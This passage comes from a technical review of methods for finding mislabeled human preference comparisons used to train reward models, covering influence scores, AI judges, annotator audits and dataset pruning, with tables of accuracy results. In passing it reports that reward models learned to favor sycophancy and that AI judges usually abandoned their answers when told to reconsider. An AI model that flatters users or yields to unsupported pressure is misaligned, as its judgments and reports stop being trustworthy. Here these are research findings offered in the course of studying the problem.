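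For sycophancy, the equivalent rule flags a comparison when the AI models rated the chosen response as more sycophantic. If the training data resemble the validation data, the rule would catch every planted flip, with a false-alarm rate of about 15% and precision of about 23%. Comparing the rule with influence isn't fair, because the same ratings decided which labels to flip. However, the rule needs a rating for each of 30,000 responses, while influence needs about 100 suitable validation comparisons and nobody has to define sycophancy in words. Influence should be most useful for biases that an expert can recognize in examples but cannot measure, though neither experiment tested such a bias.

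### Reversing labels and retraining

Min and colleagues also used the scores to find the most harmful comparisons, reversed their labels, and trained new reward models. In three versions, they reversed half as many labels as there were planted flips, the same number, or one and a half times as many. The table gives the share of validation comparisons that each model ranked as people had. The "Both" columns weight the two subsets by size, which the original paper does not do.

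| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Both | Less Sycophantic | More Sycophantic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Half as many reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Equally many reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| One and a half times as many reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
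| Original labels, no planted flips | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

All five length models scored between 47% and 49% overall, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gain of 14 percentage points in the Concise column is therefore less of a success than it looks.

The planted flips cannot explain the 49% score, since the model trained on the original labels scored the same. The data is also not too noisy to learn from. In *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark of reward models, several models rank 66% to 72% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons correctly. A small reward model that Wu trained on all of Anthropic-HH stayed above 61% even when 30% of the labels were randomly flipped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that reward models kept 79% to 93% of their best accuracy on this dataset with 30% of the labels flipped.

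A training set of 15,000 comparisons is small, but Shen and colleagues found that about 10,000 were often enough on a general benchmark. Four passes over the data may have caused overfitting, or there may have been an error in training or scoring the models. Min and colleagues do not discuss it.

The model trained with the planted flips scored the longer response higher in 47% of the validation comparisons, compared with 42% for the model trained on the original labels. Planting the bias therefore pushed the model toward longer responses, as intended. But people had preferred the longer response in 57% of these comparisons, so by that standard even the biased model chose it too rarely. Each round of relabeling moved the rate further from 57%, down to 37%. Accuracy rose on comparisons where people preferred the shorter response and fell where they preferred the longer one, for a net gain of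 about two points.

Another reason to discount the gain on the Concise set is that the same 2,629 comparisons were used both to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the result. The labels were chosen because reversing them should lower the loss on these comparisons, so higher accuracy on them is expected whether or not the reversals were correct.

Many of the reversals probably changed labels that had not been flipped. If the scores of flipped and unflipped comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 implies that about 32% of the top 984 comparisons were planted flips. The measured average precision is slightly lower than those curves predict, so the real share was probably a little lower too. Reversing all 984 would then have restored roughly 300 labels and changed nearly 700 original ones. The retraining data would have differed from Anthropic's labels on nearly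 1,400 comparisons, up from 984 before the reversals.

Yet this model did slightly better on the Concise set than the one trained on the original labels, and with 1,476 reversals the lead grew to more than five points. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals removed length bias that was already in Anthropic's data. That may be partly true, since some of those labels were wrong. But a model that had learned to favor short responses would also do better on the Concise set, and the falling accuracy on the Verbose set fits that explanation better.

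The detection results still stand, because they compare the scores with a known list of flips, which does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. But they are weaker evidence of how influence would work on a good reward model. Such a model would have learned more about quality, which could make planted flips easier to find because they would fit worse. They could also be harder to find if the model had the capacity to memorize them. The length experiment does not show that relabeling by influence produces a better reward model.

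The sycophancy experiment gives better evidence. Its models' accuracy was in the usual range for this dataset, and the largest relabeling raised it the most, from 64% to 70% (206 to 225 of 321 comparisons ranked correctly). But the sample is small and the gains were uneven, since the middle version did worse than the one with half as many reversals. The Less Sycophantic set was again used both to choose labels and to measure accuracy, and accuracy on the More Sycophantic set fell by six points. The 321 comparisons also exclude the 70% of the validation data in which the two responses had equal ratings, so the effect on a typical comparison is unknown.

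Min and colleagues only tested reversing the flagged comparisons, and deleting them might have worked better. Yeh and Li tried both with other detectors, training Llama-3-8B by DPO and scoring its responses with a separate reward model. One detector flagged a comparison when a majority of six public reward models disagreed with its label. On Anthropic-HH, deleting the flagged comparisons raised the average score from 6.00 to 7.29, and reversing them raised it to 7.01. On HelpSteer2, deletion raised the score from 6.51 to 6.83, but reversal lowered it to 5.46.

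Many of the flagged comparisons in HelpSteer2 had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, and reversing the label can't fix that. The results on Anthropic-HH are more favorable to reversal and agree with *RLTHF*, where reversing the labels that a trained reward model rejected also helped. So the better remedy seems to depend on the dataset. Deletion is also safer with influence scores, where most flagged labels may be correct, because deleting a correctly labeled comparison only loses a good example, while reversing its label creates a bad one.

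### Newer judges and newer tests

GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro are now old models, and a newer judge could easily erase the small lead that influence analysis had over GPT-4o on length flips. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with newer judges, and results on related tasks are mixed.

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) tested how well several AI models could predict which of two tutoring replies people had preferred. On 337 comparisons, their accuracy ranged from 58% to 66%, with Claude Sonnet 4 the best, and the researchers considered this too low for large-scale labeling. Judging these replies requires a sense of good teaching, so it may be harder than recognizing flattery.

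Combining several judges seems to help. In Yeh and Li's tests, using GPT-4o as the only judge and deleting the Anthropic-HH comparisons whose labels it disagreed with raised the average score only from 6.00 to 6.11, far less than using the majority vote of six reward models did. The two methods mostly differed on comparisons between responses of similar quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one and agreed with the label about half the time, so many bad comparisons stayed in the dataset.

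An AI judge may also share the bias it is meant to find. Wu had AI models choose between two responses and then told them, without giving a reason, that the other response was much better and they should reconsider. Across 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median rate of giving in was 91%. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on preferences from Gemma, a Google model given Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to favor it. Because that reward model scores responses on separate, readable criteria, the researchers could penalize sycophancy directly, without searching for individual bad labels. The penalty made the trained language models less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

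Influence methods have changed as well. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that "the influence of an example" can refer to several hypothetical changes to training, and that the choice among them affects how well influence scores identify noisy labels. Its test uses Qwen3-8B, a newer language model than Llama-3-8B, and science questions with planted wrong answers and explanations. Those errors have a correct version to check against, which a preference for a longer or kinder reply often lacks.

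## Labeling errors in the original Anthropic data

A detector that finds deliberately flipped labels may still be poor at finding real labelers' mistakes. Min and colleagues tested this on samples from the same parts of Anthropic-HH with the original labels. They trained reward models, ranked the comparisons by influence and asked people to judge those with the most harmful influence.

### The survey

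Four annotators, two of them study authors, read each conversation and chose the more helpful and honest response, as Anthropic's crowdworkers had done, but they could also call a tie. They saw the two responses in shuffled order, without the original label. They judged the 100 most harmful comparisons according to the Concise validation set, the 100 most harmful according to the Less Sycophantic set, and 100 random comparisons from each of the two training samples. A label counted as wrong if the annotator preferred the response marked as rejected.

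| Validation set | Comparisons | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Concise | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less Sycophantic | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less Sycophantic | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged comparisons had a higher rate of disputed labels than the random ones, by 34 percentage points for length and 22 for sycophancy. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±12 and ±13 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. A reader would need to check about 360 random comparisons to find 47 disputed labels, the number in the flagged length sample, and about 170 to find 55, the number in the flagged sycophancy sample.

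These intervals do not account for bias in the annotators' judgments. Two of the annotators knew what result the researchers hoped for, and Min and colleagues do not report hiding which comparisons were flagged. Even if they did, annotators could have guessed, because many flagged comparisons probably paired a long answer with a short one. Still, the annotators' expectations would have to be very strong to produce a 34-point gap on their own.

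The survey also doesn't compare influence with other ways of finding wrong labels. Sorting by the reward model's loss, or picking comparisons where the preferred response is much longer, might have turned up just as many. Influence was much better than loss at finding labels that had been flipped on purpose, but the survey did not include that comparison for the original labels.

The 100 flagged comparisons are only 0.7% of each sample. If 13% of the 15,000 labels in the length sample are wrong, the flagged list contains 2% of about 1,950 wrong labels. In the sycophancy sample, it contains 1% of about 4,950 wrong labels. Nobody judged the comparisons ranked just below the top 100, so it is unclear how far down the ranking a reviewer should go.

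### Mistakes and close calls

Some of the flagged labels look plainly wrong. One user had heard of people waiting more than ten years to become US citizens and asked how long it takes. The rejected response said in two sentences that applicants need five years of residence and a language test, and that the process then takes 8 to 12 months. The chosen response said it had no statistics, ran to several paragraphs, and confused the green card application with the citizenship application.

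Other cases are closer to a matter of taste. In one, an assistant said that Wells Fargo was older than Bank of America, and the user replied that this matched what they had found online. In the chosen response, the assistant enthusiastically thanked the user for checking its facts. In the rejected one, it said it was glad to have cleared up the question and offered more help. Min and colleagues list this as a mislabeled comparison, but a crowdworker could reasonably have preferred the warmer reply.

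"Mislabeled" in the table therefore means only that a new annotator disagreed with the old one, which happens often on this kind of task. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two researchers independently judged the same 200 pairs of responses to Anthropic-HH prompts and agreed on 78%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a similar rate, 77%, among the labelers whom OpenAI hired only to check its results. If the 18 ties in the random length sample are divided equally between the two responses, the disagreement rate is 22%, the same as between the two researchers. By that rough standard, the crowdworkers' labels in this sample were about as reliable as a second researcher's would be.

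The flagged length comparisons are harder to interpret. Excluding ties, the annotators rejected the original label 47 times and accepted it 38 times, a nearly even split. This could mean that about half of the labels are plain mistakes and the rest are false alarms, or that all 85 comparisons are close calls that people decide more or less at random. The citizenship example supports the first explanation, as does the number of ties, which was no higher than in the random sample. Several independent judgments of each comparison would distinguish the two explanations, because nearly all annotators should reject a plain mistake but they should disagree about a close call. Min and colleagues report only one verdict for each comparison and do not say how often their annotators agreed.

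Under either explanation, automatically reversing the flagged labels would achieve little. For length, it would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong. The net gain of nine could easily be due to chance. For sycophancy, the net gain would be 19, which is borderline statistically significant.

Reversal may be more useful when several judges unanimously reject a label. In Yeh and Li's tests on Anthropic-HH, reversing the labels that contradicted all six reward models' scores raised the language model's average score from 6.00 to 6.84, while deleting those comparisons raised it only to 6.28. Deletion had done better with majority votes. One would expect this pattern if labels rejected unanimously are mostly real errors and labels rejected by a majority include many close calls. The pattern did not appear on HelpSteer2, where both reversing and deleting based on unanimous votes made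 the model worse.

### Why the random samples differ

The two random samples had error rates of 13% and 33%, which should be similar if both samples represent the same data. The 20-point difference has a confidence interval of about ±11 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

The most likely reason is that the samples came from different parts of the dataset. Min and colleagues drew the length sample from all of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but drew the sycophancy sample only from the "online" part because they expected more flattery there. Bai and colleagues collected those 22,000 comparisons last, over about five weeks, using chatbots they had already trained on human feedback and updated roughly every week. Such chatbots tend to give two decent answers. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses had high scores, and people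 presumably find such pairs harder to judge too.

This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. If the online pairs were harder to tell apart, the annotators should have called more ties, but they called eight instead of 18. Bai and colleagues also expected that their crowdworkers had improved by the end of the project, which should have made the online labels better. The online part makes up only 19% of the helpfulness data. If a third of its labels are wrong, an overall error rate of 13% implies that only about 8% of the remaining labels are wrong, a lower rate than other audits of Anthropic-HH have found. The 13% could be several points too low by chance, which would reduce the conflict.

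Different standards may explain the rest. The survey's description does not specify which annotators judged which sample, and some people call ties more readily than others. Annotators who knew the study was about sycophancy may also have marked down friendly replies that the crowdworkers liked.

Each flagged list needs its own random sample as a baseline. The sycophancy list contained more disputed labels than the length list (55 against 47), but it improved on random selection by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 3.6 for the length list.

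### A larger audit with AI judges

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited all 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic-HH with a kind of influence that needs no gradients. They measured how a language model's opinion of one comparison changes when its prompt includes another comparison as a worked example. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each comparison, find the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
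2. Ask the language model Qwen3.5-9B which response is better, and record the log-probability it gives to the human label.
3. Repeat the question 15 times, each time with one of the similar comparisons and its label as an example, and average the change in log-probability.
4. Standardize that average against the averages of the 15 neighbors, and flag the most extreme comparisons in both directions.

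A very low score means that similar comparisons make the label look less plausible. A very high score usually means that the model initially gave the label a very low probability and the examples raised it only partway.

No step requires a validation set, so nobody has to guess in advance what kind of fault to look for. But like self-influence, the scores will probably miss a bias that most labelers share, because a comparison scores better when it agrees with similar ones.

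Song and colleagues then had an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, examine each flagged comparison alongside the neighbor that contradicted it most. They did the same with random comparisons and, separately, with the dataset's test split. The table shows their results next to those of the human survey.

| Audit | Judge | Flagged comparisons judged | Flagged labels judged wrong | Random labels judged wrong |
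|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, length | People | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Min and colleagues, sycophancy | People | 100 | 55% | 33% |
| Song and colleagues, training split | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8,485 | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| Song and colleagues, test split | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 448 | 31.5% | 18.4% |

The rates for random comparisons are mostly between 13% and 18%, well below the 37% and 44% rates at which people disagreed with Anthropic's labels in earlier audits. The treatment of close calls probably explains part of the gap. Gemini was told to fault a label only if it was objectively wrong and to leave close calls alone, and annotators in the human survey could call a tie. Gemini also saw which response the crowdworker had chosen, which may have made it more likely to accept the label.

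In one test-split comparison that Gemini flagged as an error, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive and insisted on being fine. The chosen response suggested trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one advised against driving if the user felt drunk and suggested a bus or an Uber instead.

Judges often disagreed about less obvious cases. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 examine the same 448 pairs from the test split. Gemini judged the label wrong in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%, and all three gave the same verdict on 48%. Three judges answering independently at those rates would agree on 33%, so the verdicts share some signal but also vary considerably by judge. Of the 191 labels that Gemini judged wrong, only 38 were also judged wrong by both other models.

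Those 38 are probably the safest to treat as errors. Song and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3.5-27B, choose the better response. It disagreed with 35% of all test labels, 83% of those that Gemini had faulted and 95% of those that all three judges had faulted. It also disagreed with 53% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, which suggests that many of these were close calls or errors that Gemini missed. But all of these judges are language models and may share preferences that people do not have.

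The larger audit also suggests that the error rate falls fairly slowly further down a ranking. In the test split, Gemini marked 53 of the first 100 flagged labels as wrong, compared with about 43 per 100 across the full list. But if 14.9% of the training labels are wrong, there are about 24,000 errors, and checking all 8,485 flagged comparisons would find only 2,750 of them, or 11%.

Song and colleagues ranked comparisons by their current loss partway through training a language model by DPO. This ranking found the labels that Gemini faulted with an AUC of 0.71, slightly better than the 0.66 for their own method. Their method has the advantage of working before any training, but influence functions need a trained reward model, so loss is the obvious baseline to compare them with. The human survey left it out.

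Correcting the errors barely changed overall accuracy. Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 training labels and deleted 974 comparisons, together 2.4% of the data, then trained a new model by DPO. Its accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. In a more careful comparison, with five shorter runs on each version of the data, accuracy on a corrected test set rose by only 0.15 points. The gain was 3.6 points on the 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed, where a benefit was most likely to appear.

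Wrong labels in a test set also make a reward model lose points for choosing the better response. If 18.4% of the labels are wrong, a model that always chose the better response would score about 82%.

### Correct labels on bad answers

A correctly labeled comparison can still teach a model something undesirable. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH, each ending in the response labeled as less harmful. They judged whether that response was acceptable, not whether it was less harmful than the alternative. In 11.8% of cases the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. In 44.5% it was harmless only because it failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because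 the alternative was worse.

Some chosen responses are also factually wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that three annotators checked 50 chosen responses from a filtered part of the dataset and found that over 40% gave an incorrect answer. The sample is small, so the true rate could be well above or below that. The figure also doesn't measure labeling errors, because the rejected responses may have been just as wrong.

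Both responses can be bad even when Min and colleagues call the label wrong. In one flagged conversation, a user corrected the assistant about who governs Myanmar. The chosen response apologized at length, condemned the military coup and described itself as a human rights organization. The rejected response was calmer, but it claimed to have already updated its databases, which a chatbot of that kind could not do. Reversing the label would train the reward model to prefer a false claim. *Wait, that's not an option* notes that when Meta collected data for its Llama 3 models, annotators could instead write their own response if neither option was good enough.

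## A simulated labeler with the wrong priorities

Reviewing comparisons one at a time can repair a dataset, but it doesn't change the labelers' habits. Min and colleagues also tried to use influence scores to correct a labeler. They used formulas to simulate both the labeler and the expert who set the standard, so the experiment tests what the influence scores can recover when nobody misreads or misclicks.

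### Two sets of weights

The simulation uses the human ratings in HelpSteer2. A simulated labeler computes a weighted sum of each response's ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and prefers the response with the higher total. The expert labels 432 comparisons and the non-expert 8,218. Min and colleagues tested five non-experts. The last column of the table, calculated from the published weights, gives each non-expert's cosine similarity to the expert, which is 1 when two labelers weigh the four ratings in the same proportions.

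| Labeler | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Similarity to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Non-expert 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Non-expert 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.32 |
| Non-expert 3 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 0.40 |
| Non-expert 4 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| Non-expert 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.32 |

The expert's weights come from a search rather than from a person. Wang and colleagues looked for the combination of ratings that gave their largest reward model its best score on RewardBench, and they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.30 and correctness 0.74. Min and colleagues dropped the helpfulness rating because it measures overall quality, and they gave correctness a weight of 1.04, which equals the sum of the two earlier weights.

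Min and colleagues drew the non-experts' weights at random, kept sets that agreed with the expert on 70% to 80% of comparisons, and discarded sets that were too similar. Even so, all five non-experts reward verbosity, which the expert penalizes, and give it more weight than correctness.

An example from HelpSteer2's annotation guidelines shows how the labelers come to disagree. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, yes or no. The guidelines rate the response "No" 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 0 for both complexity and verbosity. They give the response "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." the same ratings for correctness and coherence, but 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

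The expert scores "No" at 4 × 1.04 + 4 × 0.46 = 6.00 and the full sentence at 6.00 + 0.47 − 2 × 0.33 = 5.81, so the expert narrowly prefers "No". Non-expert 1 scores "No" at 8.4 and the full sentence at 8.4 + 3.1 + 2 × 3 = 17.5, and so strongly prefers the full sentence.

### From influence scores to new weights

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the non-expert's 8,218 labels.
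2. Calculate each comparison's influence on the loss over the expert's 432 comparisons.
3. Split the comparisons at the median score, and mark the half with the higher scores as harmful and the other half as helpful.
4. For each comparison, subtract the rejected response's four ratings from the chosen response's. The non-expert's choice in the example gives (0, 0, 1, 2).
5. Fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups, to these differences. Its four coefficients become the non-expert's new weights.

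If comparisons such as (0, 0, 1, 2) are mostly in the harmful half, complexity or verbosity will tend to get a negative coefficient, and the updated non-expert will be more likely to choose "No".

The median split marks half of the comparisons as harmful, but the non-experts disagreed with the expert on only 27% of all comparisons, so at least 46% of the "harmful" ones have labels that the expert would accept. The split would be a very poor basis for reversing labels, but here thousands of comparisons determine only four numbers, so many individual errors can cancel out.

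### The gains

Agreement with the expert on the 8,218 training comparisons rose by 15.8 percentage points, from 73% to about 89%. Cosine similarity rose by 0.45, from about 0.36 to 0.81 judging by the weights in the table. Min and colleagues also ran the update with Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors in place of influence, and both made the non-expert worse on every measure. The algorithm discards the old weights, so if the split carries no information about the labels, the new weights are more or less arbitrary.

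Min and colleagues repeated the update with random subsets of the expert's labeled comparisons, using 20 subsets of each size. They found that 50 comparisons were enough for reasonably good results.

The reward model improved much less than the labels did. Its accuracy on the expert's comparisons rose by 2.2 points, which is nine or ten comparisons out of 432. A single accuracy figure from a set that small has a standard error of about two points, and the influence scores were computed from the same comparisons. The reward model may have learned the underlying ratings too poorly for the change in weights to matter much.

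A much simpler correction would have produced about the same cosine similarity. A labeler who looks only at correctness, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.82 to the expert. This labeler would need a way to break ties, so the label agreement could be lower than 89%. Still, telling all five non-experts to "go by correctness, not length" would have fixed most of what was wrong with them.

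### A direction used as a destination

The influence formula explains why a flat boundary can separate the two halves. Suppose the reward model were linear in the four ratings. Then ∇Δᵢ would be the difference in ratings from step 4, here called rᵢ, and the score would be

Iᵢ = −(1 − σ(Δᵢ)) uᵀrᵢ, with u = H⁻¹ Σ (1 − σ(Δᵥ)) rᵥ,

where the sum runs over the expert's comparisons. The sign of the score depends only on uᵀrᵢ, so a boundary perpendicular to u separates harmful from helpful comparisons. The support vector machine should roughly recover u.

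But u is the direction in which the reward model's weights should move, so it should be added to the old weights. The algorithm replaces them with it instead. In the toy example with eight comparisons and both validation comparisons, u is 0.13 for quality and −0.37 for length. A labeler with those weights would give up almost three points of quality to make a response one point shorter. Training on correct labels gave weights of 1.33 for quality and 0.17 for length.

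The replacement probably worked on HelpSteer2 because the reward model was not very confident about the expert's comparisons. When the margins Δᵥ are close to zero, every expert comparison counts about equally, and u points roughly toward the expert's own weights. If the reward model were more confident, adding a multiple of u to the old weights would be safer than replacing them.

Influence may not be necessary in this setting. The non-expert could instead fit the four weights directly to the expert's 50 choices, which should narrow them down quite well without noise. Min and colleagues did not include this among their baselines. It requires ratings of the responses that the expert compared, which they assume the non-expert cannot see, but someone who can rate the responses in 8,218 comparisons can rate those in 50 more. Their own method also uses ratings, in step 4.

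### What real labelers would add

Both simulated labelers use the same ratings, so they can differ only in their priorities. Real people also differ in how they perceive the responses. Wang and colleagues measured agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa. Even after heavy filtering, agreement was 0.79 for correctness but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. Before filtering, it was 0.17 for coherence.

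Differences that small can change a label. If someone rated the full-sentence answer 1 for verbosity instead of 2, the expert's weights would give it 6.14 points, and it would beat "No". Two people with the same priorities would then disagree, and an algorithm that attributes every disagreement to priorities would correct one of them for no reason.

Four fixed weights also cannot describe a labeler who likes detail up to a point and dislikes it beyond that. No person took part in the update. The simulated non-expert adopted the new weights instantly and applied them perfectly to every comparison, while a human labeler would have to understand and remember the advice. Min and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that real labelers might study only the comparisons with the most extreme scores. Even that assumes labelers have some insight into their own choices, and in Wu's experiment,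 the participants who justified answers they had never picked mostly lacked it.

### Adding up scores by labeler

If a dataset records who labeled each comparison, a developer can estimate the effect of dropping one person's work by adding up the influence scores of that person's comparisons, as with groups of Chatbot Arena votes. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers had written the second sentence of each pair to agree with the first, contradict it or do neither. The estimated effects of removing a worker's examples had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects, measured by retraining without them. The model was a simple logistic regression that was right about half the time, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

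A labeler's total score can be large just because they labeled many comparisons. Suppose one labeler has 1,000 comparisons with an average score of +0.05 and another has 50 with an average of +0.5. The first has a total of +50 and the second +25, although the second labeler's comparisons are ten times as harmful on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the first average is 1.6 standard errors from zero and the second is 3.5. The total is the right number for deciding whose data to drop, but the average and its standard error are better for deciding whom to retrain.

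In real data, a labeler's total influence does not always grow with the number of examples they contribute. Among the MultiNLI crowdworkers, the number of examples did not predict influence. The most prolific worker had written 35,000, and removing them made the model worse. In a second dataset, about chemicals that cause diseases, simple rules supplied the labels instead of people. Koh and colleagues found that rules covering more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Each rule gave only one kind of label, so removing a rule that covered many examples changed the balance between the classes.

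The totals also measure labelers only relative to one another. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the comparisons sum to zero, apart from any penalty on large weights, so the influence scores sum to roughly zero too. Some labelers will therefore look harmful even if they are all excellent, and none will stand out if they all like flattery equally.

Which prompts a labeler receives can distort the comparison further. In MultiNLI, workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others, so a labeler who mostly received medical prompts could look bad when judged on a validation set about cooking. Comparing people who labeled the same items would be fairer. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, makes this possible. Two people with relevant graduate degrees and two ordinary crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 annotators, labeled each of its 10,461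 comparisons.

### Finding biased labelers without influence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added up influence scores by labeler in preference data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) comes fairly close, but it divides credit among whole datasets. Researchers who had annotator identities mostly measured agreement instead.

The simplest check is to compare each annotator's labels with a reference. While collecting data for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the researchers compared their annotators with GPT-4, found one who agreed with it only about half the time, and removed that person's labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a model that fits this case: an annotator labels a share η of comparisons carefully and picks at random for the rest. The model doesn't account for annotators who consistently prefer long answers.

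Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each annotator's reliability while training the language model. If the model gives a label probability p and the annotator's current reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

If the model gives a label a probability of only 0.2, the label is still probably correct (w = 0.69) when the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but probably wrong (w = 0.27) when it is 0.6. Each annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels, and the two estimates are updated in turn. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues found that most annotators were reliable. The labels of the rest counted for less, and the trained model improved.

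Reliability is an average over a person's labels, so it doesn't rise just because they label more examples. It is noisier for people with few labels. For someone with only five, a single label that is implausible under the model can lower the average by up to 0.2.

Judging labelers by agreement also favors the majority. If nine of ten labelers prefer long answers, a model trained on their labels will score long answers higher, and the tenth labeler will seem unreliable. If influence is measured on a validation set in which an expert prefers concise answers, the tenth labeler's comparisons should instead have the most helpful scores. This is the best argument for trying influence here, but nobody has tested it on real labelers.

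The nearest real counterpart to the non-expert's recovered weights comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They automatically extract features from the responses, then learn how much individual annotators in the Community Alignment dataset care about the subjective features. These personal weights improved predictions of the annotators' choices. The method has no expert for comparison, so it describes tastes without classifying any as wrong.

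Many datasets lack the annotator identities this requires. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators but does not identify them, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats all first annotations as one person's, all second annotations as another's, and so on. The fourth and fifth of these stand-ins scored the two responses in a pair further apart than the others did. That may have little to do with the annotators, because HelpSteer2 used a fourth and fifth person only when the first three strongly disagreed. Even true identities may be too coarse if, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, working conditions change how the same person labels. Influence scores could be added up by session as easily as by annotator.

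Removing suspect labelers can change the resulting labels as well as the amount of noise in the data. In the PluriHarms ratings of harmful prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened for it in advance.

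## Pruning a dataset of summary comparisons

A developer who has no time to read the flagged comparisons can delete them and retrain the reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested this on OpenAI's TL;DR summaries and presented the results at a 2025 workshop on unreliable data.

To save compute, the researchers kept only comparisons in which at least one summary had 24 tokens or fewer, which left about 8,500 of the 64,832 that OpenAI released. They also removed the source posts, leaving only the summaries as input to the reward model. They then trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B for roughly 200 updates. Using conjugate gradient, they estimated each training comparison's influence on 100 random validation comparisons, deleted the most harmful training comparisons and retrained from the original checkpoint. As two baselines, they deleted comparisons at random or by gradient similarity.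 They tested each retrained model on 1,000 other comparisons.

### Labels without their posts

Removing the posts changed what the labels mean. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI collected the labels. Labelers read a Reddit post, which Fein and Aranguiz-Dias mistakenly call a news article, and chose the better summary. Their instructions listed six criteria, roughly from most to least important: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Without the post, a reader can judge only clarity and concision.

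In one post, a vet's assistant says that a drug called Comfortis is the only treatment that still works on the local fleas. One of the two summaries lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to. Detecting this error requires the post, so a model given only the summaries cannot do it.

Reward models normally rely heavily on this information. With the posts included, OpenAI's larger reward model preferred a post's real title to a random one 98.5% of the time, and an original summary to one with the people's roles reversed 97% of the time. Without the post, the first test would be guesswork and the second nearly so. More recent reward models also depend on the prompt. In *Poolwise* (2026), they matched a response to its own prompt rather than to random ones 94% to 97% of the time.

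Suppose a labeler rejects a fluent summary because it gets the story wrong and chooses a clumsy but accurate one. Without the post, a reward model can't check accuracy, so the comparison appears to favor clumsy writing. It could easily rank among the most harmful, although its label is correct and would teach an ordinary reward model something important. Pruning this dataset therefore removes an unknown mix of wrong labels and correct ones that the model can't learn from without the post. The 100 validation labels have the same problem, which adds noise to every influence score.

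The model can still learn from style and length. In three sets of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers chose the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time. Length may matter more in the pruned dataset, because keeping comparisons with at least one short summary probably increased the length differences.

### A gain of 15 test comparisons

Deleting the most harmful 10% of comparisons, about 850, raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this was the largest gain from any amount they tried, but that it was not statistically significant. With 15% deleted, accuracy was about the same as with the full dataset. Using gradient similarity to choose which comparisons to delete worked no better than choosing them at random.

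On 1,000 test comparisons, a gain of 1.5 points means 15 more correct answers. The 95% interval around a single accuracy p is

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/1000),

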